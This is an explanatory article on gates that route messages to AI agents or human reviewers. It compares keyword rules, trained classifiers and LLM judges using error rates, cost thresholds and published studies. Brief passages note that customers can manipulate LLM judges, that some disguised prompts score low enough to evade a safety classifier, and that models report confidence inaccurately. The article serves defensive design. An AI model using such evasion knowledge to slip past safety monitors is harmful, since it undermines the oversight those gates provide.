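# Keyword rules, trained classifiers and LLM judges for sending sensitive messages to a human

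## What does a gate in front of an AI agent do, and how is it scored?

AI agents answer users or do tasks for them, such as explaining a fee, moving an appointment or cancelling an order. Most now run on large language models (LLMs). The organisations that run them usually want a person to handle messages where a wrong answer could do real harm. A gate checks each incoming message before the agent reads it and routes it to the agent or to a person. Sending a message to a person is usually called escalation.

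If a bank's support agent treats the message "my card was stolen" as an ordinary question, it will search the help pages and may confidently give an outdated phone number, delaying the customer when time matters. freeCodeCamp's *How to build an AI support agent*, a tutorial by an engineer who works on financial software, starts from this case and gives each message one of three routes. The agent can answer from the documentation, decline with a stock reply if the question is about something like the weather, or hand the conversation to a person, as it should when a card is stolen.

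The decline route keeps harmless off-topic questions out of the human queue, but it may also catch requests that need a person, such as closing an account, if the documentation doesn't cover them. The tutorial's design therefore escalates any off-topic message that touches money, identity or account state, along with unclear cases. *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) describes an option between answering and escalating, in which the support agent of the software company Intercom can ask users whether they would like to talk to a human. Scoring depends on whether a person gets the message, so a stolen-card report that receives a polite refusal fails just as badly as one that receives a wrong answer.

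Gates come in three kinds. A rule gate applies hand-written conditions, such as keywords, text patterns or tests on form fields. The bank's rule gate might escalate any message in which "stolen" appears within a few words of "card".

A trained classifier is a model fitted to messages labelled by people or another model. It gives each new message a score. The bank picks a threshold and escalates every message that scores above it.

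An LLM judge is a large language model that receives a message and a written policy, such as "reports of theft, loss or fraud", and returns a verdict on whether the message falls under the policy.

### Where a check can sit

A gate in this sense acts before the agent answers. Many published systems also run later checks, whose results are easy to confuse with a gate's. *Guardrails and human review*, OpenAI's guide for developers, lists four positions for checks: on the user's input, on the agent's final output, around a single tool call (such as one that cancels an order), and at a pause where a person approves an action. An input check can keep the agent from starting until the check finishes, or it can run in parallel with the agent to save time. OpenAI recommends the blocking option when starting the agent is costly or risky. Input checks run only for the first agent in a chain, so a message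 that one agent passes to another isn't checked again unless developers add a separate check.

jxnl.co's *Two-Stage Triage System*, a design by Jason Liu for a service that answers patients, puts several of these positions in a row. Gate 1 reads the raw message for signs of risk and escalates when in doubt. If the message passes, the system searches its knowledge base, and Gate 2 asks whether the retrieved passages are enough to answer from. If they are not, the case goes to a human or the system asks a clarifying question. Only then does the agent draft an answer, and a last filter checks the draft against policy before the patient sees it. Gate 1 knows nothing about how good the answer would be, and Gate 2 knows a good deal, but a patient with chest pain should never get as far as Gate 2 merely because the knowledge base has a decent page on chest pain.

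In that design, an answer is the positive outcome, so a "false positive" is a message the system answered when it should have escalated. Most of the literature treats escalation as positive, which makes the same event a false negative. The terms "miss" and "false alarm" avoid this confusion. A miss is a sensitive message that the gate lets through to the agent, and a false alarm is a harmless message that it sends to a human.

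Real deployments combine a gate with later review. Grow Therapy, a US company that connects patients with therapists, runs an AI coach that clients use between sessions. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) covers about 350,000 of its conversations. The gate is a separate safety LLM that reads each client message while the coaching model writes its reply. The client gets the reply only if the safety model finds nothing serious. Otherwise the system pauses the conversation, shows crisis resources and notifies the therapist. Afterwards another LLM scores every conversation for quality, and clinicians read a selection. These reviews revealed that the gate was needlessly sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources. Such findings can improve the gate, but they come too late for the client in the conversation under review.

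Alibaba split the work differently in a field experiment on its shopping platform Taobao. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 680,676 chats from the experiment. The company first sorted incoming chats into those the agent might handle, under 10% of the total, and those only people would handle. Because workers could not watch every AI chat closely, an algorithm monitored the agent's chats and flagged those that seemed to be going wrong. Only the sorting step is a gate, since the algorithm responds to trouble that has already begun, including customers who have lost patience.

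Some studies measure escalation only from the agent's reply. *SCOPE* (2026) includes such a test for customer service. An LLM judges whether the conversation warranted a human and whether the agent's last reply connected the user with one, and the agent passes if the two answers match. Giving out a phone number does not count as connecting the user. This is a sensible test of an agent, but a high score does not show that a gate reading only the incoming message would have caught the same cases.

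A gate's error rates also depend on whether they are counted per message or per conversation. If its errors are independent, a gate that raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless messages will interrupt nearly 10% of harmless ten-message conversations. A ten-message conversation also gives the gate several chances to detect that a person is in trouble.

### Counting the errors

Three measures describe a gate's errors. Recall, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of sensitive messages that the gate catches. Specificity is the share of harmless messages that it lets through. Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of escalated messages that are sensitive. The base rate is the share of all incoming messages that are sensitive. It depends on the traffic, so changing the gate does not affect it.

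Take a gate with a recall of 95% and a specificity of 99%, and send it 100,000 messages.

| | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive messages | 1,000 | 100 |
| Caught | 950 | 95 |
| Missed | 50 | 5 |
| Harmless messages | 99,000 | 99,900 |
| False alarms | 990 | 999 |
| Precision | 49% | 8.7% |

The gate is the same in both columns. At a base rate of 1%, about half of the messages that reach the reviewers are sensitive (950 of 1,940). At 0.1%, roughly one in twelve is, because there are a tenth as many sensitive messages and about the same number of harmless ones.

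People reliably underestimate this effect. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculates it for software that watches computer logs for break-ins. The paper assumes a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to real intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. The problem is less severe in support traffic, where sensitive messages are far more common than break-ins, but the same arithmetic applies.

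Tests overstate a gate's precision when sensitive messages are more common in the test than in real traffic. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a crisis filter from the health company Verily on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises. The filter missed 9 crises and raised 7 false alarms, so its precision in the test was about 99%. For traffic in which 2% of messages are crises, Nelson and colleagues project a precision of 72%, with an uncertainty range of 58% to 82%. The range is wide because the projection depends on only seven false alarms. OpenAI's general moderation model raised one false alarm in the test and would have a precision of 90% at the same base rate, but it missed 523 of the 900 crises, so precision without recall is a poor measure of safety.

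Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is an even worse measure. The gate in the first column of the table is right 98.96% of the time, which is less often than a gate that never escalates anything, at 99%. Yarullin reports more than 98% accuracy for the model that handles most of Intercom's escalation decisions. Escalations may well be common enough there for that figure to be informative, but it doesn't show how many people who needed a human didn't get one.

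### Setting the threshold

A classifier's score becomes a decision only once somebody picks a threshold. If costs are known, the threshold should be set so that each case gets the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that action fits a less probable class. Elkan (2001) states this principle in general form in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

Let *p* be the probability that a message is sensitive, *c* the cost of a human review and *m* the cost of a miss. Escalating costs *c* whatever the message turns out to be. Letting it through costs nothing if the message is harmless and *m* if it is sensitive, so *pm* on average. Escalation is the cheaper choice when *c* < *pm*, that is, when

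*p* > *c*/*m*.

A correct escalation should carry the same cost as a mistaken one, because both take up the reviewer's time. A common mistake is to count the correct one as free because no error occurred. Elkan uses a bank-loan example to show how cost tables of this kind contradict themselves. Here the mistake would give a threshold of *c*/(*c* + *m*), which is nearly right when a miss (*m*) costs far more than a review (*c*) but quite wrong when the two costs are close.

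With *c* = $5 and *m* = $5,000, the threshold is 0.001. The bank should send a person any message with more than one chance in a thousand of being sensitive, so it should accept a queue that consists mostly of false alarms. In the table's first column, reviewing all 100,000 messages would cost $500,000, while the gate costs $9,700 in reviews and $250,000 in misses. If lowering the gate's threshold raised recall to 99% and reduced specificity to 90% (invented figures, but not outlandish ones), reviews would rise to about $54,000, misses would fall to $50,000, and the total would drop from $259,700 to about $104,000. Precision would fall from 49% to 9%, so a manager who tuned for precision would choose the original threshold, which costs more than twice as much and misses more sensitive messages.

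The formula assumes that *p* is a true probability, but a raw score often is not. Developers commonly train classifiers on data in which half the examples are sensitive, and these classifiers overstate the risk in ordinary traffic. Elkan gives a correction for the change in base rate, which is valid if each kind of message, sensitive or harmless, looks the same in both settings. For a model trained on an even split and used where 1% of messages are sensitive, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a real probability of 1%, and the bank's threshold of 0.001 corresponds to a score of about 0.09. The formula also assumes that a review prevents the whole loss. If reviews prevent only 80% of it, the threshold rises to *c*/(0.8*m*).

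Nobody will agree on *m* for a suicidal message, but the formula can still be used to work out the *m* that a service's threshold implies. A service that pays $5 per review and escalates only above a probability of 20% is acting as if a miss cost $25, and its managers can be asked whether they agree with that figure.

Thresholds usually end up far above *c*/*m* because there are too few reviewers. Suppose the bank's staff can read 500 of the 100,000 messages. The best it can do is rank the messages by their probability of being sensitive and escalate the top 500. If 1,000 of the messages are sensitive, recall cannot exceed 50%, however good the ranking. If the 500th message has a 20% chance of being sensitive, the working threshold is 0.2, which is 200 times the threshold based on costs alone. The next message has almost the same probability, so leaving it unreviewed carries an expected loss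 of about $1,000. A $5 review could prevent that loss, so the bank should hire more reviewers.

Sending more messages to review, however, can make reviewers less careful. Axelsson expected a security officer who gets mostly false alarms to learn to ignore all alarms, even with time to investigate each one. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business on approving agents' actions, warns that sending everything to review produces rubber-stamping. So putting a message in the queue does not guarantee that *m* is avoided, and how well a threshold of one in a thousand works depends on how carefully people review the messages it sends them.

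### How many sensitive cases a test needs

A vendor may report that its gate missed no sensitive messages in testing. How much this shows depends on how many the test contained. If a gate misses a fraction *q* of sensitive messages, the chance that it catches *n* in a row is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *q* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if a gate misses none of *n* sensitive messages, its miss rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" for samples of more than 30 to surgeons who had not yet seen a serious complication in a procedure.

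To show that a gate's miss rate is under 1%, a tester needs about 300 sensitive cases with no misses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact figures for safety tests of AI models as 299 trials without a failure for a rate of 1%, and 2,995 for 0.1%. Harmless messages don't count toward these totals, so if 1% of messages are sensitive, someone has to label around 30,000 randomly chosen messages to find 300 sensitive ones. The freeCodeCamp engineer tuned every threshold on ten labelled tickets and names this as the project's main weakness. Even if all ten had been sensitive and the gate had caught every one, the result would still have been compatible with a true miss rate of 26%.

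The 300 cases also have to be independent. Test sets often consist of a few templates with many paraphrases, and a gate that catches one paraphrase will tend to catch the others. By the standard correction that Kaur uses, 300 messages in groups of ten, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 158 independent messages. The test cases must also resemble the messages the gate will receive. Language models wrote the Verily test messages, and 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk outright, so a low miss rate on them is good evidence mainly about people who say plainly what is wrong.

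Random samples of real traffic avoid that problem, but they contain few sensitive cases. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,493 sessions with a mental-health chatbot called Ash. Ash's classifiers flagged 76 sessions (1.02%), and clinicians confirmed all 76 as correct escalations. The team then checked 1,200 random sessions for missed crises and found none. By the rule of three, up to 0.25% of sessions could still contain a miss, or about 19 across the whole study, which would put recall at 80%. The paper also cites an audit of 20,000 real conversations that found no missed escalations over suicide. If the auditors checked every conversation and about 1% were sensitive, the same calculation allows up to 3 misses against about 200 catches, so recall for that kind of crisis would be above 98%.

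## How does each kind of gate reach its decision?

Every gate interprets a message and applies a policy to it. For a rule gate, people write the instructions for both steps in advance. A trained classifier learns both from labelled examples. An LLM judge receives the policy as written text and relies on its general language training to interpret the message.

### Rules

A rule gate first converts the message to lower case, straightens curly apostrophes and removes stray spaces, so that "STOLEN" and "stolen" become the same string. It then splits the string into words, usually at spaces and punctuation marks, and compares the words with its patterns.

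Most patterns are regular expressions, a text-matching notation that nearly all programming languages support. A regular expression can match any of several words, or two words with a limited gap between them. It can also require word boundaries, so that a match must begin and end where a word does. Word boundaries stop "kill" from matching the middle of "skills", but they also stop it from matching "killed" and "killing", so the rule writer has to list those forms separately or add a step that reduces words to their stems.

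A keyword gate needs a separate rule to handle negation. The simplest version checks the few words before the keyword and cancels the match if they include "not" or "never".

Other rules ignore the text and check a structured field, such as the amount on a dispute form or the account type. The field needs no interpretation if it was filled in correctly.

Suppose the bank's gate escalates a message when any of these is true:

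- "stolen", "stole" or "lost" stands within five words of "card"
- the message contains "fraud", "scam" or "unauthorised"
- the message contains "kill" or "suicide"
- the amount on an attached dispute form is over $1,000

A keyword doesn't count if "not", "no", "never" or a word ending in "n't" is among the three words before it.

| Message | Needs a person? | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
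| My card was stolen | Yes | "stolen" is close to "card" | Hit |
| Someone else is spending my money | Yes | Nothing matches | Miss |
| How do I kill the process? | No | "kill" matches | False alarm |
| My card was not stolen, I found it | No | "not" cancels "stolen" | Correct pass |
| Can't log in, stolen card | Yes | "can't" cancels "stolen" | Miss |
| Which skills do you hire for? | No | The word boundary rules out "kill" | Correct pass |
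| My card was stollen | Yes | The misspelling matches nothing | Miss |
| Please refund this (form amount: $4,000) | Yes | The amount is over $1,000 | Hit |

The gate catches two of the five sensitive messages. These examples were chosen to include awkward cases, so the result doesn't estimate real recall, but the cause of each failure is hard to remove. The gate misses "Can't log in, stolen card" because the splitting step removes the comma, so the negation check applies "can't" to "stolen". Making the check stop at commas would send that message to a person, but it would also make "My card was not, thank God, stolen" a false alarm. The gate misses "Someone else is spending my money" because it contains no word that anyone would list under theft. Adding the phrase "spending my money" would catch it, but would also flag harmless messages such as "I keep spending my money on takeaways".

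Looser matching helps with misspellings. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source program that sorts incoming requests between language models. Its keyword rules offer two alternatives to exact patterns. One is BM25, a scoring formula from search engines that gives rare words more weight. The other cuts text into three-letter pieces and fires when the keyword and the request share enough of them, with a default similarity threshold of 0.4. Compared word with word, "stolen" (sto, tol, ole, len) and "stollen" (sto, tol, oll, lle, len) share three of six distinct pieces, a similarity of 0.5. The rule would therefore catch a message that misspells "stolen" this way, but it would also escalate one about buying stollen, the Christmas bread.

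### When the rules read tags instead of text

The support agent described on freeCodeCamp routes tickets with a short Python function that makes no model calls, so the same inputs always give the same route. The function checks its conditions in a fixed order. It escalates tickets that are off-topic and risky, are invalid or spam, have any risk flag, or score above 0.7 for prompt injection (text meant to override the agent's instructions). Harmless off-topic tickets get the stock reply. For all other tickets, the function checks the results of the documentation search and escalates if the search found nothing or the best passage scored too low. The remaining tickets go to the model that drafts answers. Fifteen unit tests cover the function's branches.

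The engineer gives three reasons for keeping a language model out of this decision. A customer can manipulate a model into a different verdict, a model's behaviour can change after an update even if nobody changed the code, and a model that both decides and answers tends towards answering.

The first two reasons apply equally to triage, the step before the function. Triage reads the ticket and sets tags, such as a scope label and the flag "lost_or_stolen_card". The function receives these tags but never the ticket's text. Triage wraps the customer's text in delimiters and marks it as untrusted data, which is a precaution for language models, so a model evidently does at least part of the reading.

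If triage recognises fraud in the earlier message "someone else is spending my money", it sets a flag and the function escalates the ticket. If it doesn't, the list of flags is empty, the ticket looks like an ordinary question, the search finds a decent page on budgeting, and the function sends the ticket to the drafting model. All fifteen tests still pass, because they check what the function does with given tags, and it handled these tags correctly. A deterministic decision is therefore no evidence that triage read the message correctly. Measuring such a gate's recall requires testing it on raw messages.

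The design sends unclear tickets to a person, but that is no help when triage is confident and wrong.

The minimum score for a retrieved passage, 0.30, is uncertain because it came from one gap in a plot of only ten tuning tickets. The engineer writes that with fifty points the gap might have been at 0.42, and with a hundred the right answer might have been a separate minimum for each domain. Three of the ten tickets contained several requests. The function escalates the whole ticket if any part raises a flag, so a customer with four routine questions and one risky one waits for a person on all five. The engineer considers this a defect and would split such tickets first. The engineer's top change would be to label 30 to 50 real tickets by hand before writing any tuning code.

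Liu and colleagues built a general system that separates reading a message from deciding where to send it. Their router has thirteen types of signal, and each signal returns a yes or no with a confidence. Some signals are simple checks, such as for keywords, the language of the message or the user's role. Others use neural networks to detect personal data or attempts to break the model's rules. An administrator combines the named signals with AND, OR and NOT, for example "theft keyword OR similar to known fraud reports, AND NOT a bank employee". The router sends messages to language models, but a human queue could also be a destination.

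These conditions check only whether a signal fires. If a fraud signal fires at 0.65, they treat a message that scores 0.64 the same as one that scores 0.01. An administrator can reduce this loss of detail by defining the same signal several times with different thresholds.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier first turns the message into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The oldest method counts words. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) gives each ticket up to 100,000 numbers, one for each word or pair of neighbouring words in the vocabulary. A number is high when its word or pair is frequent in the ticket and rare in other tickets. A standard method called logistic regression then learns a weight for every number from 33,486 labelled tickets, and adds up the weighted numbers to score each of eight queues. A classifier for sensitive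 messages built this way can learn that "process" lowers the score, so a message with both "kill" and "process" scores lower than one with "kill" alone.

Word counts treat "money" and "funds" as unrelated. An embedding model is a neural network that places texts with similar meanings close together, whatever words they use. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, use a small one to turn each message into 384 numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₃₈₄. Logistic regression supplies the weights *w* and a constant *b*:

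*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₃₈₄*x*₃₈₄ + *b*

*p* = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*))

The second line converts *z* into a score *p* between 0 and 1. The filter, which blocks harmful prompts, acts when *p* reaches a threshold of 0.25, which is equivalent to *z* reaching −1.10. The weights set the direction of a flat boundary through a 384-dimensional space, and changing the threshold shifts that boundary forwards or backwards. One family of disguised attacks scored so low that Ahmed and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.03, or *z* = −3.48, to catch it. Shifting the boundary that far also catches harmless messages. Developers need new training examples to change the boundary's direction.

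That design leaves the embedding model unchanged and trains only the weights on top. Fine-tuning adjusts the network itself. Developers usually start from an encoder, a network that takes in the whole message at once, relates each word to the words on both sides of it, and produces a score without writing any text. A fine-tuned encoder called DistilBERT chose the right queue for 87.7% of Gupta's tickets, compared with 84.7% for logistic regression on word counts. Short IT tickets are full of words that indicate the right queue, so the larger model had little room to improve on word counts.

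Guard models are language models fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard series is the best known. A guard model with a fixed set of categories belongs with the trained classifiers because its policy is in its weights, even though it writes its label as text. Some models fall between trained classifiers and LLM judges. For example, *GLiGuard* (2026) is a compact encoder that takes label names and descriptions as input, so an operator can use a different set of labels without retraining it.

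Whoever labels a classifier's training data decides what it learns to flag, and for large datasets the labeller is now often another model. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained encoders to recognise harmful chatbot replies, using 563,216 exchanges labelled by majority vote of seven automated judges. The judges agreed poorly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.23, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For a second training set, the team kept only the exchanges that either no judge or at least five judges labelled harmful. This raised the kappa to about 0.81 but discarded 45% of the data, including the ambiguous exchanges where a classifier most needs guidance.

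A classifier's score can also mean different things. For the bank's gate, it is the probability that a message is sensitive. In Gupta's system, it is the classifier's confidence that it has picked the right queue, and every ticket scoring below 0.60 goes to a person. With assumed costs of 1 for a human decision and 5 for a wrong queue, this cutoff reduced wrong automatic routings from 15.3% of tickets to 3.5%, and the average cost from 0.763 to 0.472. At those costs, a machine should route a ticket only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. But the 0.60 cutoff worked best on the tuning data, which means the classifier was right more often than its scores suggested.

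Escalating messages when a classifier has low confidence works well for avoiding misfiled tickets but poorly for finding sensitive ones, because a classifier can have high confidence on a message it should never have handled. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, measured this with decision models, a new type of model that takes a text and a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option without generating text. One of them, a commercial model called Jev, sorted requests to a virtual assistant into 150 kinds. With a confidence threshold that kept errors near 5% on requests that belonged to one of the 150 kinds, Jev accepted 31% of the requests that belonged to none of them. When Rafe and Das added "out of scope" as an explicit option, the figure fell to 19.5%. A gate should therefore check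 directly whether a message needs a person.

### Two thresholds and a middle band

Keywords and an encoder work together in a gate for chatbots that teach school pupils, which Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EGS*, describe. The team began with about 20,000 harmful keywords and ranked them by how strongly each one points to an unsafe message. The ranking score is a ratio of odds:

*S* = [(unsafe messages with the word + 1) / (unsafe messages without it + 1)] ÷ [(safe messages with the word + 1) / (safe messages without it + 1)]

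A word that occurs in 40 of 1,000 unsafe messages and 2 of 1,000 safe ones would score about 14, or (40 + 1) / (2 + 1). Adding 1 to each count prevents division by zero. "Hate speech" and "commit crimes" can score high, but pupils need both phrases for ordinary questions about law and civics. Experts reviewed the top of the ranking, removed or downplayed phrases like these, and added some that were missing from it. The final list has 350 keywords that stop a message immediately.

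Messages that contain none of the 350 keywords go to a fine-tuned encoder, which scores each sentence separately and gives the message the highest score. If three sentences score 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95, the message scores 0.95, whereas the average would be 0.33. A pupil therefore can't hide one harmful sentence in a page of harmless ones. However, the encoder judges each sentence without the ones around it, and a long message has more chances to set off a false alarm.

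The system blocks a message that scores above 0.92 and passes one that scores 0.04 or less. Anything in between goes to a small language model, which assigns it to one of seven risk categories or to a safe fallback. The chatbot then follows special instructions for that category when it answers. For example, a pupil who asks for urban horror stories gets a note about anxiety and sleep and a suggestion to talk to someone they trust if they have been feeling low. No person takes over. An escalation gate could use the same two thresholds to send the middle band to ordinary reviewers and everything above it to an urgent queue.

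Fei and colleagues chose thresholds of 0.04 and 0.92 by trying 100 values for each and keeping the pair with the best F1 on validation data. F1, a kind of average of precision and recall, doesn't account for the cost of a miss. Based on the bank's costs, the lower threshold would be a probability of 0.001.

The training data for this gate shows how a classifier learns to avoid the false alarm on "kill the process". One message labelled safe asks how to "kill" all "zombie child processes" from the command line, and enough examples like it teach the encoder that "kill" is harmless in that context. Another message, labelled unsafe, asks for a ghost story so scary that it would stop someone going to the bathroom at night. That label suits a school but not a bookshop, which would have to relabel the data and retrain the encoder to use it.

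### LLM judges

An LLM judge's prompt contains the policy, the message and the required form of the answer. The bank's policy might say: "Escalate if the customer reports theft, loss or misuse of a card or account, whether or not they use those words. Do not escalate general questions about spending." The message "someone else is spending my money" falls under the first sentence, which a capable model can apply without labelled examples.

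Because a program has to act on the answer, the prompt specifies a fixed format. *AdaGuard* (2026), a guard model for policies that users write themselves, writes one short analysis and then the identifiers of the rules that the text violates, or a reserved code if it violates none. Models don't always follow the format. Gupta asked four small or older models for a queue and a confidence in JSON, a format that programs can parse. One of them, a version of Llama 3 8B, often used up its output allowance on an opening pleasantry, and 15.1% of its answers in that setup were unreadable. Gupta's threshold policies send unreadable answers to a person, which is the right default for any gate.

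A usable confidence score is harder to get from an LLM judge than a label. In one setup, GPT-4o mini reported a confidence of 1.000 for every ticket but was correct on about 45.9% of them, so no threshold could have separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Developers who run a model themselves can instead read the probability it assigns to each permitted answer. Rafe and Das tried both methods on decisions from customer service, invoicing and similar workflows. With Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, a gate could accept at most 12% of decisions at a 5% error rate using the reported confidence, and 28% using the probabilities. Both shares are low partly because the reference answers came from another model, which agreed with itself only about 74% of the time.

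*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's current guard model, a compact LLM judge fine-tuned from a model with 4 billion parameters. It takes a policy in free text and a user's message, with an optional image and an optional reply from the agent. The template puts the policy first, then the conversation, then the output format. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the violated categories if the operator asks for them. The operator can also have the model write an explanation before the verdict.

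Without a custom policy, the model uses a built-in list of harms such as violence, malware and fraud. That list is of little use for escalation because a customer whose card was stolen has said nothing unsafe. The bank therefore has to supply a policy that defines "unsafe" as "needs a person". On test sets with custom policies, the model reached an F1 of 0.84 for finance and 0.86 for tax. With the explanation switched on, F1 rose to 0.89 for tax but fell from 0.91 to 0.86 for the general safety policies, so the explanation is better treated as a record for reviewers than as a way to raise accuracy.

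Redefining a word like "unsafe" in the prompt may not change how a model applies it. *SingGuard* (2026) warns that putting a new policy into the prompt does not guarantee that a guard model's judgment will follow it. Its remedy is to train the model on the same message under several edited policies that change the correct label. Rafe and Das measured a related effect by attaching the names "yes" and "no" to the wrong descriptions. Jev changed 50.5% of its answers and Gemma-4-31B 17.2%, which means they often followed the name instead of the description. When the options were named with digits or random letters, Jev changed at most 2.8% of its answers. A bank that writes its own prompt should therefore give the two outcomes neutral names. Nemotron's users can't do this because "safe" and "unsafe" are built into its output, so they should test with special care whether it labels victims of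 crime "unsafe".

A judge is convenient because the operator can change its policy by editing text. If the bank decides that its agent can handle lost cards, it can delete the word "loss" and the new policy applies from the next message. A classifier would need new labels and retraining. But an edit can also change verdicts on messages it wasn't meant to affect, so the bank still has to rerun its test set after every edit.

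An LLM judge may give different answers on different runs, so some operators run it several times and take a vote. Suppose each run misses 10% of sensitive messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and the runs are independent. Requiring two votes out of three to escalate then misses 2.8% of sensitive messages and wrongly flags 0.7% of harmless ones. Requiring only one vote reduces misses to 0.1% but raises false alarms to 14.3%, which suits a service where a miss is a thousand times as bad as a review.

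Repeated runs of the same model are not independent. If a model misreads a message because the policy doesn't mention the situation, it will probably misread it all three times. Varying the model or the prompt makes the errors more varied, and the share of answers that agree can then serve as a confidence score. Gupta calculated this score from eight combinations of model and prompt. A correct answer scored higher than a wrong one between 59% and 77% of the time, compared with 50% for a random score.

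### Latency and cost

A gate that must finish before the agent can proceed delays every message. An LLM judge's delay depends mostly on how much it writes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards for chatbot replies. The one that reasons before its verdict writes about 238 tokens (words or pieces of words) and takes about 10 seconds, while the one that returns only a label takes 68 milliseconds. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system built to stay under 100 milliseconds for 90% of calls, excluding network time. Its verdict is a single token, and it stores the processed form of its fixed instructions, which make up about 93% of the input. Storing instructions this way means that a long policy adds little delay after the first call.

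A gate's speed depends on its hardware as well as its design. Jeon and colleagues measured a median of 917 milliseconds for Llama Guard 4 on older V100 chips, handling one exchange at a time. Singh and colleagues measured 44 milliseconds for the same model on a newer H100 with different inputs, and 33 for Nemotron 3.5. Models are therefore best compared within a single study. On the V100 machine that Jeon and colleagues used for Llama Guard 4, a fine-tuned encoder with 150 million parameters took 15.7 milliseconds.

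Costs differ just as widely. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) puts fine-tuned encoders at $7.03 to $10.90 per million requests on one dataset, and prompted commercial LLMs at $463 to $2,702. Rafe and Das ran open models on rented chips. One with 27 billion parameters, Qwen3.6-27B, cost $0.07 per thousand decisions when it wrote its answer directly and $0.62 when it reasoned first. Their figures are for a chip that is always busy. At a quarter of that load, each decision costs four times as much.

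For most services, these sums are small compared with the cost of human reviewers. At $2.70 per thousand, judging the bank's 100,000 messages costs $270, the same as 54 human reviews at $5 each. A judge would recover that cost by preventing 54 of the example gate's 990 false alarms, or a single miss. A ten-second delay before every reply is harder to justify.

The figures in the table come from different machines and tasks, so only the large gaps mean much.

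| | Rule gate | Trained classifier | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for building it | None | Often thousands (33,486 in Gupta) | None, or a few examples in the prompt |
| Where the policy is | In word lists, patterns and field tests | In the labels | In a written text |
| Upkeep when the policy changes | Edit the conditions, test again | Relabel, retrain, test again | Edit the text, test again |
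| Latency | Under 1 ms (Liu and colleagues) | 15.7 ms for an encoder (Jeon and colleagues), 37.6 ms for an embedding model with a classifier on top (Ahmed and colleagues) | 33 ms for a label from a small model (Singh and colleagues), about 10 s with reasoning (*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*) |
| Cost per thousand decisions | Negligible computing time | $0.007 to $0.011 (*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*) | $0.07 to $0.62 for an open model (Rafe and Das), $0.46 to $2.70 for commercial ones (*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*) |

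## How many sensitive messages does each kind miss?

In published tests, keyword lists have caught between 14% and 99% of the texts they should have caught, trained classifiers between 40% and 99%, and LLM judges between 65% and 100%. These ranges overlap so much that knowing only the kind of gate doesn't help much in predicting how many messages it will miss. Much of the spread comes from where the developers set the threshold and what the test messages were like. Nearly all the tests concern mental-health crises, so the results apply only loosely to a bank.

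### Narrow and broad keyword lists

*DialogGuard* (Luo, 2025) tested lists of phrases for five kinds of harm in chatbot replies, such as insults and manipulation, on a public dataset with human labels. To avoid false alarms, Luo included only phrases that point strongly to harm and left out ambiguous words like "manipulate" and "secretly". The lists caught 14% of the manipulative replies and about half of the privacy violations, with the other three kinds in between. At least 86% of each list's flags were correct.

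The 99% comes from a list with the opposite aim. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that the US telehealth company Cerebral used to find crises in patients' chat messages. The system first kept only messages that matched at least one of 275 words and phrases, including some as broad as "feel terrible" and "negative thoughts". A classifier based on phrase frequencies then scored those messages, and crisis specialists read the ones it flagged.

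In October 2022 the system processed 102,471 patient messages. About 9,800 matched the list, and only 5.7% of those were crises. The list's recall was 99.3%. The classifier raised precision to 66% but missed more crises than the list did. Of the 17 missed crises that the team reviewed, four matched no term on the list, and the classifier scored the other 13 too low. The four contained phrases such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist", which are obvious additions to the list in hindsight.

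The true recall was probably lower, for two reasons. A table in the same paper lists 28 crises, not four, among the messages that matched nothing, which would reduce the list's recall to 95%. The team also counted an unmatched message as harmless unless other staff came across it and reported it, as company policy required them to do for every crisis.

A keyword list can catch nearly all sensitive messages if a person or another filter then checks what it flags. At Cerebral, the list alone would have sent specialists more than 300 messages a day.

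### Different gates on the same text

The most useful comparison of a keyword list with an LLM is *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026). The team collected what teenagers at raised risk of suicide typed on their phones in messages, searches and notes. Trained raters labelled 171,468 entries from 22 participants and found that 749 (0.44%) referred to suicide. The team then tested its own keyword list and GPT-4o mini, prompted with a few examples, on the same entries.

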